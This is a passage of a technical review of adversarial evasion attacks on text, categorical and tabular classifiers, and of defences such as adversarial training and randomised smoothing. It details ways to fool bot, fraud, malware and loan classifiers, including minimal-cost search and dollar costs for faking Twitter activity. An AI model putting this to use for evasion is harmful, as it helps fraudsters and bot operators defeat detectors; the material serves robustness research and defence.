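An attack that saves queries is faster only if its own calculations take less time than the queries it avoids. With WordNet replacements, BBA averaged 485 queries per Yelp review against the large version of XLNet, while PWWS averaged 1,107. If both attacks made one query at a time, BBA would be faster if its calculations for each query took less than about 1.3 times as long as the query itself. Lee and colleagues found that BBA succeeded sooner than PWWS on this classifier.

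That test favours BBA because XLNet is large and slow to query. The BBA paper reports no such comparison for the LSTMs, which are much faster to run. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, a greedy search on Yelp reviews took about 0.02 milliseconds per query. At that speed, fitting a Gaussian process and scoring the candidates would almost certainly take longer than running the queries it saved.

Tests on images show the same trade-off. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks without model access, compared a label-only Bayesian attack with a simpler one called RayS. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often when few queries were allowed, but RayS did much better given the same computing time.

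### Newer ways to save queries

Several newer text attacks reduce the number of queries without using a Gaussian process. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes a search that removes each half of a text in turn and keeps splitting the half that matters more. This search would find an influential word in a 136-word review in about 15 queries instead of 136, but it can miss an influential word in the half that matters less overall. The paper's own method lets the attacker split the text into more parts, which takes more queries but misses fewer words.

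*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) builds a dictionary of substitutions from prior data and reuses it on new texts. Its attack on sentiment classifiers averaged 27.49 queries and succeeded 99.70% of the time. BBA used 54 to 110 queries on short film reviews with WordNet or embedding-based substitution lists. The two results are not directly comparable because BBA starts afresh on each input, while the dictionary requires data in advance. BBA cannot measure a margin when the attacker sees only labels. For that setting, *PivotAttack* (2026) uses a bandit method and tests it with limits of 50 to 500 queries.

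Work on Bayesian attacks on images has continued with *GRAPE* (2026), which tests a new high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation method on two image datasets. In these attacks, the attacker adjusts continuous pixel values rather than choosing between categories.

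## Tabular records with costs and validity rules

Most of the attacks described so far limit the number of features an attacker may change. That limit suits a list of 20 similar logs better than a loan application or a card payment record, where every column means something different. Some values in these records cannot change, others have to change together, and one change may be free while another costs thousands of dollars.

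### One loan application

Suppose a bank's classifier refuses the following application but would approve it if total debt were no more than 90,000.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Age | 41 |
| Annual income | 40,000 |
| Mortgage debt | 90,000 |
| Card debt | 10,000 |
| Total debt | 100,000 |
| Purpose of the loan | Holiday |

An attacker with a budget of one feature lowers total debt to 90,000. The classifier approves, but the record now lists debts of 90,000 and 10,000 with a total of 90,000, which a one-line check in the bank's software would reject. To keep the sum right, the attacker also has to set card debt to zero, and this second change exceeds the budget. A real applicant could make both changes at once by paying off the card, which would cost 10,000. Changing the purpose to "home repairs" counts as one change and costs nothing.

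Dyrmishi and colleagues sort validity rules into three kinds. Mutability rules specify which features an attacker cannot alter, such as age. Structural rules set the permitted type and range of each value. For example, income cannot be negative, and the loan's purpose must be one of the listed options. Rules between features limit how their values relate, as with the sum above or a cap on the loan as a share of income. FEAT's swaps always satisfy the structural rules for categories but can break rules of the other two kinds.

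When categories are encoded as binary indicators, measuring the distance between records has the same problem as counting changes: it treats every swap as equally large. Replacing one category with another always moves the record a Euclidean distance of √2, whether the change is from "holiday" to "home repairs" or from "unemployed" to "employed".

### Searching a graph of allowed changes

*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, by Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, replaces the budget with a graph. Each node is a record that the attacker could produce, and each arrow is an allowed change with a cost. An attack's cost is the sum of the costs along its path. One arrow can change two features at once, as when an attacker pays off a card. Impossible changes have no arrow, so if an attacker can buy extra tweets but not delete old ones, no arrow lowers the tweet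 count.

Uniform-cost search visits records in order of their cost from the original, so the first misclassified record it visits is the lowest-cost attack, but it may have to visit a huge number of records first. A*, a standard method for finding short routes, saves work by adding an estimate of the remaining cost to each record's cost so far and continuing from the record with the lowest total. It still finds the lowest-cost attack if the estimate is never too high.

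For example, suppose a linear bot detector classifies accounts with scores above 0 as human, and an attacker's account scores −0.9. Raising the number of replies by one step adds 0.5 to the score, raising the account's age by one step adds 0.3, and each step costs 1. No step adds more than 0.5, so the attack costs at least 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8.

| Account | Cost so far | Least cost to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
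| Original | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Replies up one step | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Age up one step | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Replies up two steps | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Replies and age up one step each | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

A* starts from the original account, moves to the account with replies raised by one step, and then to the account with replies raised by two steps, which fools the detector at a cost of 2. It doesn't need to explore further changes after the age change, because any attack that starts with the age change costs at least 2.2.

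### When the proof holds

The proof compares the attacker's path with a straight line. A path of allowed changes is at least as long as the straight line between its two ends. That line is at least as long as the distance from the starting record to the decision boundary, even if no real record lies at the nearest point. This distance is therefore a safe estimate, provided that the cost of each change is a distance between the two records. For a linear classifier it has an exact formula,

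least cost to come = |score| ÷ ‖w‖*,

where the score is measured from the decision threshold and ‖w‖* is the size of the classifier's weights in a measure that matches the cost. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes, ‖w‖* is the largest absolute weight.

For a neural network, the attacker needs a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, which takes far more computation. Kulynych and colleagues also tried estimating the distance by using the gradient to treat a curved classifier as linear near each record. This estimate can be too high, so the proof no longer applies. In their test, every attack found this way still had the lowest possible cost, but computing the gradients took as much time as the shorter search saved.

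The guarantee covers only the records in the graph. If the graph's designer leaves out a change that a real attacker could make, the true minimum cost may be lower. The printed scoring rule also needs correcting, because it adds only the cost of the latest change to the estimate, while A* requires the cost of the whole path. As printed, the rule can score a long series of low-cost changes better than a single change that costs slightly more than each of them.

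To show why uniform-cost search is too slow, the paper estimates that it would take 36 years on a graph with two features that can each move up to 30 steps in either direction. This estimate is far too high because it counts 4³⁰ sequences of steps, many of which lead to the same record. There are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 different records, which a computer can search almost instantly. The real data do need a better method, because 11 features divided into 20 ranges each and six apps that an account may or may not have used give up to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ possible accounts.

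### The price of fooling a bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that detected Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. It classified 41 accounts in the test set as bots. On average, it took 2.2 changes to get one of these accounts classified as human, and 3.9 to get it classified as human with at least 75% confidence. A change moves a feature to the next of its 20 ranges or switches one app on or off.

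A* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search. Multiplying its estimate of the remaining cost by five made it about a thousand times faster, but guaranteed only that the attack would cost at most five times the minimum. Even so, every attack that only had to flip the prediction had minimal cost. Hill climbing, which keeps only the most promising account at each step and offers no guarantee, also found a minimal-cost attack in each of these cases, so on this classifier the proof mainly confirmed that a simple search was good enough.

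The true minimal cost, found using the graph, was up to 26 times higher than the distance to the boundary computed by letting features take any real value. It was up to 486 times higher when the attack had to reach 75% confidence. An analysis that ignores the permitted values can therefore make a classifier look much weaker than it is.

The lowest-cost attacks often fail against classifiers other than the one they were built for. When Kulynych and colleagues tried them on four other classifiers trained on the same data, between 38% and 74% still worked, compared with 84% to 100% of attacks built for 75% confidence. An attacker who can only practise on a surrogate classifier should therefore aim for more confidence than the minimum needed to evade it, even at a higher cost.

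A further test measured costs in dollars. Online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, so the attacker could only increase those four features. An attack existed for 70% of the accounts, at an average minimal cost of $35.70. Attacks that reached 75% confidence existed for only 19% of the accounts, at an average minimal cost of $57.60.

These figures are lower bounds and may be far too low. The cheapest attack cost $0.02, less than the price of a single like. Unless this is due to rounding, the price of raising average likes per tweet was probably calculated as if the account had only one tweet. For an account with 500 tweets, raising the average by one takes 500 likes, or $12.50. Buying extra tweets would also lower this average, and the graph doesn't seem to include that effect.

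The graph is still useful when the attacker sees only scores and cannot compute a safe estimate. Kulynych and colleagues used hill climbing to add dummy packets to encrypted web traffic, so that a classifier could not tell whether someone had visited a monitored site. The search succeeded on all 577 recordings with an average of 12 extra packets, while existing defences added as many as 3,000. The result indicates how little padding could be enough, but it is not a usable defence, because the search placed each packet after seeing the whole recording, which a person loading a page cannot do.

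### What the attacker stands to gain

A criminal may prefer an expensive attack that pays well to a cheap one that doesn't. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, define the utility of an attack as

utility = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

where g is what the attacker earns if the changed record x′ gets past the classifier, and c is the cost of turning x into x′. The attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least τ, the smallest profit worth having.

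Their example is a detector of fraudulent payments that uses the amount and the device as inputs. If disguising the device costs $300, an attacker with a fixed budget of $100 never does it. An attacker who weighs the gain against the cost won't do it for a $200 payment, which would lose $100, but will for a $2,000 payment, which would make $1,700. A detector that withstands every attack costing up to $100 could therefore still miss the largest frauds.

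If every version of a record brings the same gain, the only change from the earlier problem is that each record has its own budget, g(x) − τ. This simplification doesn't fit the payment example, because the attacker can change the amount. Cutting a $2,000 payment to $900 might get it past the detector for free, but the attacker gives up $1,100.

Kireev and colleagues also let an increase in a feature cost more than an equal decrease, whereas the A* proof uses distances that are the same in both directions. A defender could still get a safe estimate by using the lower of the two costs for both directions, but that estimate would rule out fewer records.

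Their attack needs scores but no gradients, and it explores the graph by greedy best-first search, which follows the most promising record. Its stated aim is only to find some attack within the limit. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe it as finding the lowest-cost path that flips the prediction, but greedy search doesn't in general guarantee that.

The method depends on the attacker's costs, which a defender may not know. According to Kireev and colleagues, a lower bound is enough, because a system that is robust at those costs is also robust against anyone who pays more. Overestimating the costs would give false assurance. The attacker's gain can also be reduced to account for the risk of being caught. For example, a 10% chance of losing $5,000 lowers the gain by $500.

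### Evolution first, gradients later

Even a search with the right prices can get stuck if it changes one feature at a time. In the loan application, lowering card debt first breaks the sum, and so does lowering total debt first. A search that rejects every invalid record would never reach the second change. The attacker can combine the two into one arrow of the graph, or let the search pass through invalid records while measuring how badly each one breaks the rules. For the sum, the violation is

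|total debt − mortgage debt − card debt|.

For a rule that a loan may be at most five times income, it is max(0, loan − 5 × income). Both are zero when the record obeys the rule.

MoEvA (2021) uses such measures in a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of changed records, combines and randomly alters them, and selects the best for the next round. Dyrmishi and colleagues trace MoEvA to CoEvA2, an attack on credit scoring with four aims: a wrong prediction, small changes, a valid record and a financial gain for the attacker. CoEvA2 needed hand-set weights for these aims, whereas MoEvA balances its aims automatically.

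A common way to do this is to keep every record that no other record beats on all the aims. In the loan example, one record might have the lower total debt, but the separate debts no longer add up to it. Another might have no card debt but still list the old total. Combining the two changes gives a valid application that the classifier approves. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output, but it has to evaluate many records over many rounds.

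CAPGD (2024) instead adapts projected gradient descent by including rule violations in its objective. It also repairs records to satisfy equality rules, adjusts its step size, carries some momentum from earlier steps and restarts from random points.

Repair can undo an attacker's progress. If a step lowers total debt to 95,000 without changing the mortgage and card debt that make it up, recomputing the total puts it back at 100,000. The useful changes are to mortgage and card debt, which affect the score both directly and through the total. If the approval score falls by 0.01 for each thousand of card debt and by 0.02 for each thousand of total debt, paying off a thousand on the card raises the score by 0.03. An attack that uses only the slope for card debt would estimate a third of that increase.

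If an attack penalizes rule violations, its search may still accept a small violation that raises the classifier's error enough to outweigh the penalty. A final check therefore still has to discard invalid records.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MoEvA on those where CAPGD failed. If the fast attack takes time t₁ and succeeds on a share p of the records, and the slow one takes t₂, the average time is

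t₁ + (1 − p) × t₂.

As a hypothetical example, if the gradient attack takes 1 second per record and succeeds on 60% of them, and MoEvA takes 100 seconds, running MoEvA only on the failures reduces the average time per record from 100 seconds to 41. The combination succeeds at least as often as either attack alone, provided MoEvA gives the same result for each record as it would by itself. If the gradient attack succeeds only 2% of the time, the average rises to 99 seconds, so the combination saves almost no time against the most robust classifiers. It also requires white-box access, which MoEvA alone does not.

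The developers of MoEvA, CAPGD and CAA tested all three attacks on botnet traffic, phishing sites and peer-to-peer loans. According to a review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only the paper on CAA measured efficiency. Four of the five reviewers helped develop MoEvA, and three of those four also developed CAPGD and CAA. The reviewers nevertheless see little evidence that combined attacks consistently beat strong single ones.

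Some newer models for tables learn from examples supplied with each query instead of being trained afresh for each task. In 2025 the same reviewers called the behaviour of such techniques under attack "completely unexplored". Kazoom and colleagues successfully attacked one such model, TabPFN, but they set no limit on the number of changes, so their success is weak evidence of how such models would withstand an attacker who has to submit valid loan applications.

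### Staying close to real records

Some attacks are designed to learn from data what a real record looks like, which avoids having to write down every rule. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a record into a list of 8 or 16 numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a record. Once the VAE has been trained on real data, small changes to the list should produce other realistic records.

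The attack encodes a record as a list z, adds a change δ, decodes the result and computes the classifier's margin. It then adjusts δ by gradient steps, up to 300 times, to minimise

λ × max(0, −margin) + ‖δ‖².

The first term is zero once the classifier is wrong, and the second keeps the new list near the old one. The weight λ can make the attack stop before it succeeds. If the margin starts at −0.5 and λ = 1, leaving the record unchanged gives a value of 0.5, so minimizing the formula favors no change over any successful δ whose squared length is above 0.5. In one test on census data, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% but also made the changes larger.

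The table compares the attack with ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) on a simple neural network. An outlier is a changed record whose list of numbers is unusually far from those of the training records.

| Data | Categorical features | PGD: success, outliers | VAE attack: success, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 8 of 12 | 95.8%, 78.2% | 51.0%, 16.5% |
| Phishing sites | 29 of 86 | 96.8%, 100% | 98.0%, 17.8% |
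| German credit | 11 of 19 | 89.5%, 21.3% | 9.4%, 0% |
| Electricity prices | 1 of 8 | 62.6%, 0% | 80.2%, 3.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 0 of 16 | 85.4%, 0.5% | 90.8%, 5.5% |
| Forest types | 44 of 54 | 95.0%, 100% | 88.7%, 36.1% |

On the census, phishing and forest data, PGD often produced outliers, meaning records unlike any real one, and the VAE attack produced far fewer. But PGD could move each feature by up to half its range, and a tighter limit might have produced fewer outliers. On the electricity and digit data, which have almost no categories, PGD produced fewer outliers than the VAE attack.

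The attack failed on the German credit dataset because 1,000 records were too few to train a good VAE. The VAE's decoder reproduced only 74% of the categories correctly, so encoding and decoding an application changed about three of its 11 categories before the attack began. The method also has no way to keep fixed features such as age unchanged.

The outlier rates may also be too low, because the printed formula compares a distance with a limit meant for the squared distance. With 16 numbers in the list, the limit should be about 5.1, but the formula uses 26.3. If the program follows the formula, it misses many outliers for both attacks.

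He, Stevens and colleagues multiply the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers, which gives 42.6% for the census data. This product equals the share of attacks that succeed without producing outliers only if successful attacks produce outliers as often as failed ones. Given the same figures, the true share could be anything from 34.5% to 51.0%.

The attack changed 4.7 of the 12 census features on average, and three attempts to reduce that number largely failed. One penalised the total size of the changes, which cut the success rate from 51% to 29% but still left 4.6 features changed. He, Stevens and colleagues conclude that most of the changes are necessary. Another possible explanation for the high count is that a decoder rarely reproduces a number exactly, so almost any decoded record may count as having changes in all four numerical features.

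A record can look typical and still break a rule. The decoder might return a mortgage debt of 89,700, a card debt of 10,200 and a total of 99,500. Each value is plausible, but the total is 400 too low. Stoian and colleagues (2024), cited by Dyrmishi and colleagues, found that up to 99% of the records from some tabular data generators violated rules. A generator can help an attacker avoid unusual records, but a program still has to check or repair the generated records.

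### Does the changed record have to exist?

Researchers disagree about how much of this a general attack needs. Orsini and colleagues treat validity rules as an optional plug-in for AdvCat. Pierazzi and colleagues argued in 2020 that changed features must correspond to a real object, such as working software. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Gressel and colleagues also argue that plausibility depends on the object before feature extraction, since a change that looks large in the features may be invisible in the object.

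How well a plug-in can rule out impossible inputs depends on what the attacker submits. A loan applicant fills in the features directly, so rules about feature values can catch most impossible applications. A malware author submits a program, from which a scanner extracts signatures. A list of signatures may obey every known rule even if no working program has exactly that list. Adding code to trigger one harmless signature might also trigger three others. To test such an attack, someone has to build the program, run it and scan it again.

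Even where rules about values are enough, the attack needs to apply them during the search, not just filter the results afterward. If each swap in an intrusion report independently had a 50% chance of being possible, only about 3% of reports with five swaps would pass the filter. An attack with a high success rate before filtering could therefore produce very few usable reports.

The best argument for also testing without the rules is that they can be wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that incomplete rules let invalid records through and that poorly specified ones can exclude possible attacks. A program that learns rules from past data might produce a rule that nobody under 25 has a mortgage, only because no such person has applied before. A bank that tested its classifier only on records obeying that rule would miss any weakness involving applicants under 25 with mortgages.

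Kireev and colleagues require changes to be feasible, but allow changes that alter the correct answer. They consider an attack a threat whenever the attacker reaches the goal within budget. This makes sense for fraud and bots, since a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent after the attacker changes the device, and a bot with more replies is still a bot. It works less well for loans. An applicant who pays off a card has become a better risk, and approving the loan may be correct, whereas an applicant who falsely reports a lower debt has deceived the bank. The two applicants' records can be identical, so no rule based on features can distinguish these cases.

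Among the 53 studies in the 2025 review, feasibility gets more attention than the other questions about realism.

| What the study considers | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any kind of feasibility | 44 |
| Permitted types and ranges | 38 |
| Features that cannot change | 33 |
| Rules between features | 28 |
| All three kinds of rule | 13 |
| Whether the record looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the correct answer stays the same | 6 |

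A study can count toward the 44 just by keeping values within their permitted range. Nineteen studies explicitly enforce rules between features, and 13 use indirect means, mostly generative models; some do both. The reviewers mark feasibility as "not considered" for FEAT and PCAA.

These counts can't show how often researchers build and test a real object, as Pierazzi and colleagues demand, because the reviewers excluded attacks that operate before feature extraction. A study that rewrites a program and then scans it would normally not be among the 53.

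## Training classifiers to withstand these attacks

Adversarial training attacks a classifier while it is still learning and teaches it to classify the changed inputs correctly. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss on the training data. Adversarial training adjusts them to

minimise the average over training inputs of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where x′ differs from x in at most ε features.

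The inner maximum is an evasion attack. Every update of θ changes the classifier, so an attack that worked on an earlier version may no longer work. The defender therefore has to generate new attacks for each batch of training inputs in every pass through the data.

### What an attack costs inside a training loop

If the training set has 10,000 intrusion reports, an attack that takes 0.3 seconds per report, roughly FEAT's speed on this data, adds 50 minutes to each pass. An attack that takes 100 seconds per report adds about 11.6 days. Over 20 passes, the first adds about 17 hours and the second about 231 days, so an attack that is fast enough for a one-off test can be too slow for training.

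Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues worked with tables of about 100,000 records, where one discrete attack takes 1 to 10 seconds, so attacking every record once would take between 28 hours and 11.6 days. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) describes their solution, which is to train a robust neural network once and reuse the embeddings it has learned for the categories. Boosted trees and random forests that take these embeddings as inputs become more robust without adversarial training of their own.

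These estimates assume the program attacks one input at a time. A gradient-based attack can process a whole batch at once, but this is harder for a search that takes a different path on each input. A defender could also save time by using a weaker attack, but according to *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), adversarial training tends to help only if the attack is powerful enough.

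### Training on PCAA's probabilities

Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAdvT) uses PCAA, the attack that optimises a table of probabilities, as the inner attack. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) describe it in the published version of the PCAA paper. Starting from an already trained classifier, PAdvT repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training inputs and run PCAA on all of them in parallel.
2. Draw several changed inputs from each resulting table of probabilities.
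3. Update the classifier to lower its average loss on the drawn inputs.
4. Raise the penalty weight λ if the tables exceeded the cross-entropy limit ζ on average, and lower it if they stayed below.

In symbols, the classifier minimises what PCAA maximises:

min over θ of max over π of { average loss − λ × max(0, Σ −log π(i, x_i) − ζ) }.

Xu and colleagues used AG's News, a collection of news articles, to compare PAdvT with ordinary training and with training on HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps. The table gives the classifier's error rate under each attack.

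| Training | No attack | HotFlip | PCAA | One-pass greedy | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% |
| HotFlip | 14.0% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| PAdvT | 14.6% | 45.4% | 49.5% | 44.7% | 50.7% |

The attacks probably changed up to four characters, because the searches' results on the ordinary classifier almost exactly match their success rates at that limit. PAdvT beat HotFlip training by 14 to 16 percentage points under every attack, more than the 10% that Xu and colleagues mention in their text. But the full search still fooled the PAdvT classifier on about 42% of the articles it had classified correctly, assuming the articles it had originally misclassified stayed misclassified.

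PAdvT also raised the error rate on unaltered articles by six points. If all errors are equally bad and every attacker uses the full search, PAdvT leads to fewer errors than ordinary training only when attackers change more than about 15% of the articles. Few news sites face that many attacks, but a fraud detector might. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues report a similar trade-off for fraud detection. Their training prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and lowered performance by less than 7% when there was no attack.

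The second test used IMDB film reviews, with synonyms as the permitted replacements. It included two defences that depend on word embeddings. One trains on embeddings shifted a small distance in any direction. The other, ASCC, assumes that similar words have nearby embeddings and trains on the worst mixture of a word's synonyms. The table gives the error rates of an LSTM. The genetic attack evolves a population of changed reviews.

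| Training | No attack | Genetic attack | PCAA | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.5% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| HotFlip | 17.4% | 50.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Shifted embeddings | 32.5% | 56.6% | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| ASCC | 17.8% | 20.1% | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| PAdvT | 18.6% | 22.3% | 33.9% | 37.3% |

PAdvT came close to ASCC without relying on distances between embeddings, which makes it useful for data where those distances aren't meaningful. The size of the gap is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists PAdvT's error rates as 26.0% under the genetic attack and 35.5% under PCAA, which would put ASCC ahead in every column.

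Xu and colleagues didn't test PAdvT on the intrusion or gene data because they considered those datasets too small. All their evidence for a general defence therefore comes from text, even though the main argument for PAdvT is that it works where text defences don't apply.

A very small limit on changes (ζ = 0.1) gave most of the protection. The LSTM's error under the full search fell from 94.9% to 41.3%, while its error on unaltered reviews rose only from 15.5% to 16.1%. Quadrupling ζ lowered the error under attack by another 3.5 points and raised the error on unaltered reviews by another 2.3. But if the cross-entropy summed over all words is at most 0.1, at least 90% of the reviews drawn in training are unchanged. Such a light attack seems unlikely to have had so large an effect. Either PCAA often exceeded the limit during training, or the program averages the cross-entropy over the words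 instead of summing it.

Xu and colleagues also used PCAA with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changing the prediction when the input changes. The results on AG's News were nearly the same. In one setting, the error was 13.9% without an attack and 51.3% under the full search. The choice between the two training objectives therefore matters much less here than the choice between PCAA and HotFlip as the training attack.

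### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

PAdvT needs a neural network, because PCAA follows gradients. An earlier method works with any learning algorithm and any attack. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, call it RAD, for retraining with adversarial examples:

1. Train a classifier on the data.
2. Attack every malicious training example.
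3. Add each changed example to the data, labelled malicious, unless it is already there.
4. Repeat until the attack produces nothing new.

RAD attacks only malicious examples, since a spammer has no reason to make a genuine email look like spam. In the experiments, the loop usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Running that many rounds on 10,000 malicious examples would still take 58 to 231 days of computing if each attack took 100 seconds.

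When the loop stops, the data already contain the attack's best change to each malicious example. The training loss therefore includes the loss under attack, plus the losses on changed examples from earlier rounds. Those extra losses can't be negative, so a low training loss guarantees a low loss under attack. The guarantee depends on keeping every added example, so a defender who removes some to restore the balance between spam and genuine email loses it.

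The guarantee covers only the training examples and the attack the defender used. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if real attackers find better changes. Their attack picks a feature at random, tries all its values, keeps the best one and moves on to another feature. It repeats this from several random starting points to reduce the risk of getting stuck in a local optimum.

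For this attack, they prove a weaker bound that allows for missed attacks. If there are 1,000 malicious examples and the search misses the best change 5% of the time, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 69 misclassified examples. However, the defender can't know the miss rate without knowing the best changes. Li and colleagues found that the miss rate fell quickly as they added starting points.

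On Enron emails with 30 yes-no features, RAD was nearly as good as a method that solves the whole training problem as one large integer program, and it was much faster. The integer program can't handle more than about 30 features, so the two methods weren't compared on inputs as large as the malware report, which has 5,000 signatures.

### Training without attacks

In twenty passes of adversarial training, the classifier trains on perhaps 20 changed versions of each intrusion report, out of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ possible versions with five changes. This small sample can be enough, because a classifier can learn from a few examples to resist many similar attacks. But the examples all come from one search method, so the classifier may learn to resist only the kind of change this method tends to find.

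*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) makes the same argument about adversarial training in general. Generated attacks may not cover all possible ones, adding enough of them takes too much computation, and the classifier can overfit to a specific attack. The paper instead proposes regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty approximates the average effect of random noise without generating noisy examples. But the approximation is accurate only for small amounts of noise, and swapping one category for another is not a small change.

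Zhou and colleagues designed a penalty for categorical data based on a robustness measure they defined, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG). IGSG reflects both the shape of the classifier's decision boundary and how sensitive the classifier is to each feature. Adding the penalty to the training loss discourages the classifier from relying heavily on individual features. Computing the penalty requires gradients but no search for successful attacks.

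An integrated gradient, the first part of the name, averages the slope along the whole path between two values, rather than using the slope at one end. The earlier one-feature example, where the margin is −0.1 + 0.2·e(2 − e), shows why this suits categories. Moving from e = 0 to the other category, at e = 3, lowers the margin by 0.6. An ordinary gradient uses only the slope at e = 0, which is 0.4, and so predicts a rise of 1.2. The average slope along the path is −0.2, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct change of −0.6. A smoothed gradient averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the input, so one unusual point has less influence.

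Zhou and colleagues report that their training improved accuracy under attack by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average over the best existing robust training methods, most clearly on high-dimensional data. A 12-point gain is substantial, but a gain of 0.4 points could easily be chance, since success rates in the FEAT experiments moved by two points for no clear reason.

Penalising gradients can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. If the gradients are close to zero at real inputs but a full swap still changes the prediction, they give an attack little information about which features to change. FSGS would still find the swap, because it tries every swap. An integrated gradient reduces this risk by including slopes further along the path, but tests of such a defence should still include a search that does not use gradients.

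### Sensitive features and a greedy assessment

*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) traces a classifier's vulnerability to sensitive features and to the amount of information the classifier keeps about its inputs. Suppose the true threat level of an intrusion report depends on only five of its 20 logs. A classifier that also responds to the other 15 gives the attacker 15 more logs to exploit.

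Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. A classifier that ignores most of its input may depend more heavily on the rest. The intrusion classifier in the FEAT experiments, for example, relied mainly on a single log. An attacker facing such a classifier has fewer useful changes to choose from, but may need only one of them to evade it.

Bao and colleagues also propose using a greedy search to certify the robustness of any classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. But a greedy search that finds no attack has ruled out only the inputs it tried, so it does not certify that no attack exists within the budget. Lee, Yuan and colleagues make this point about heuristic searches in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*.

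A failed greedy search can become a certificate if the submodularity ratio γ is known. Rearranging the guarantee for greedy search gives

best possible gain ≤ gain of greedy search ÷ (1 − e^(−γ)).

Suppose the margin starts at −0.40 and greedy search raises it by 0.20 using its whole budget. If γ = 1, the best attack can raise the margin by at most 0.32, to −0.08, so no attack within the budget can succeed. If γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.51, so a successful attack remains possible.

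Smoothness alone does not guarantee a usable γ. In the earlier example with changes A, B and C, the margin was smooth but γ was 0. So if the smoothness condition only limits curvature, the method of Bao and colleagues estimates robustness but does not certify that no attack exists.

### Certificates by majority vote

Randomised smoothing does give a certificate, but it changes how the classifier makes predictions. It creates many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one, and returns the class with the most votes. An attacker who changes a few features affects only some of the copies, so a large enough majority can't be overturned.

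For the intrusion report, suppose each copy keeps each log with probability 0.2 and otherwise replaces it with another action at random. If the attacker changes one log, only a fifth of the copies keep the change, so no class can lose more than 20 percentage points of the vote. A class with 75% keeps at least 55% and still wins. With two changes, it could lose 36 points and fall to 39%, so the certificate covers one change but not two.

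Five changes can reduce the majority by 67 points, enough to overturn even a 99% majority. To certify five changes at that majority, each copy could keep only about one log in eight, or an average of 2.5 of the 20 logs. A classifier may be unable to recognise an urgent intrusion from so few logs. Defenders therefore usually train the underlying classifier on noisy copies too, although the certificate is valid however they train it.

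The right noise depends on the data. A health record has up to 826,000 possible entries, few of which are present, so switching each one with a probability of 1% would add about 8,000 false diagnoses. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* handles such sparse data by allowing different probabilities for adding and removing entries.

The program can't classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote from a sample. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that the certificate therefore holds only with high probability, and that it guarantees that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

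Smoothing and adversarial training can be combined, since training on attacks often also enlarges the certificates. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* left this combination for later work because the usual gradient attack is poorly suited to discrete data. Xu and colleagues suggest that PCAA could help extend certified defences to categorical inputs, but they also left this for later.

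### From one search method to a stronger one

Without a certificate, a defender has to judge robustness from the attacks tried so far, and a single attack can understate the error rate. On IMDB, the LSTM trained on HotFlip's swaps had an error rate of 51% under the genetic attack and 75% under the full search. A defender who tested it only with the genetic attack would have missed almost a third of the errors that the full search could cause.

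Training on a stronger attack helped against weaker ones. On AG's News, the PAdvT classifier had an error rate of 45% under HotFlip, compared with 60% for the classifier trained on HotFlip. PAdvT also protected nearly as well against the full search as against PCAA, with error rates about one point higher on AG's News and three points higher on IMDB. The full search chooses which features to change before it tests combinations, so an attack that chooses features and values together might be more effective.

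Measuring robustness requires testing several attacks, because accuracy on unaltered inputs is not a reliable guide to it. *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark of robustness on tabular data, found that networks with similar accuracy on unaltered inputs differed widely in accuracy under attack. Generating extra training data sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered inputs but reduced accuracy under attack.

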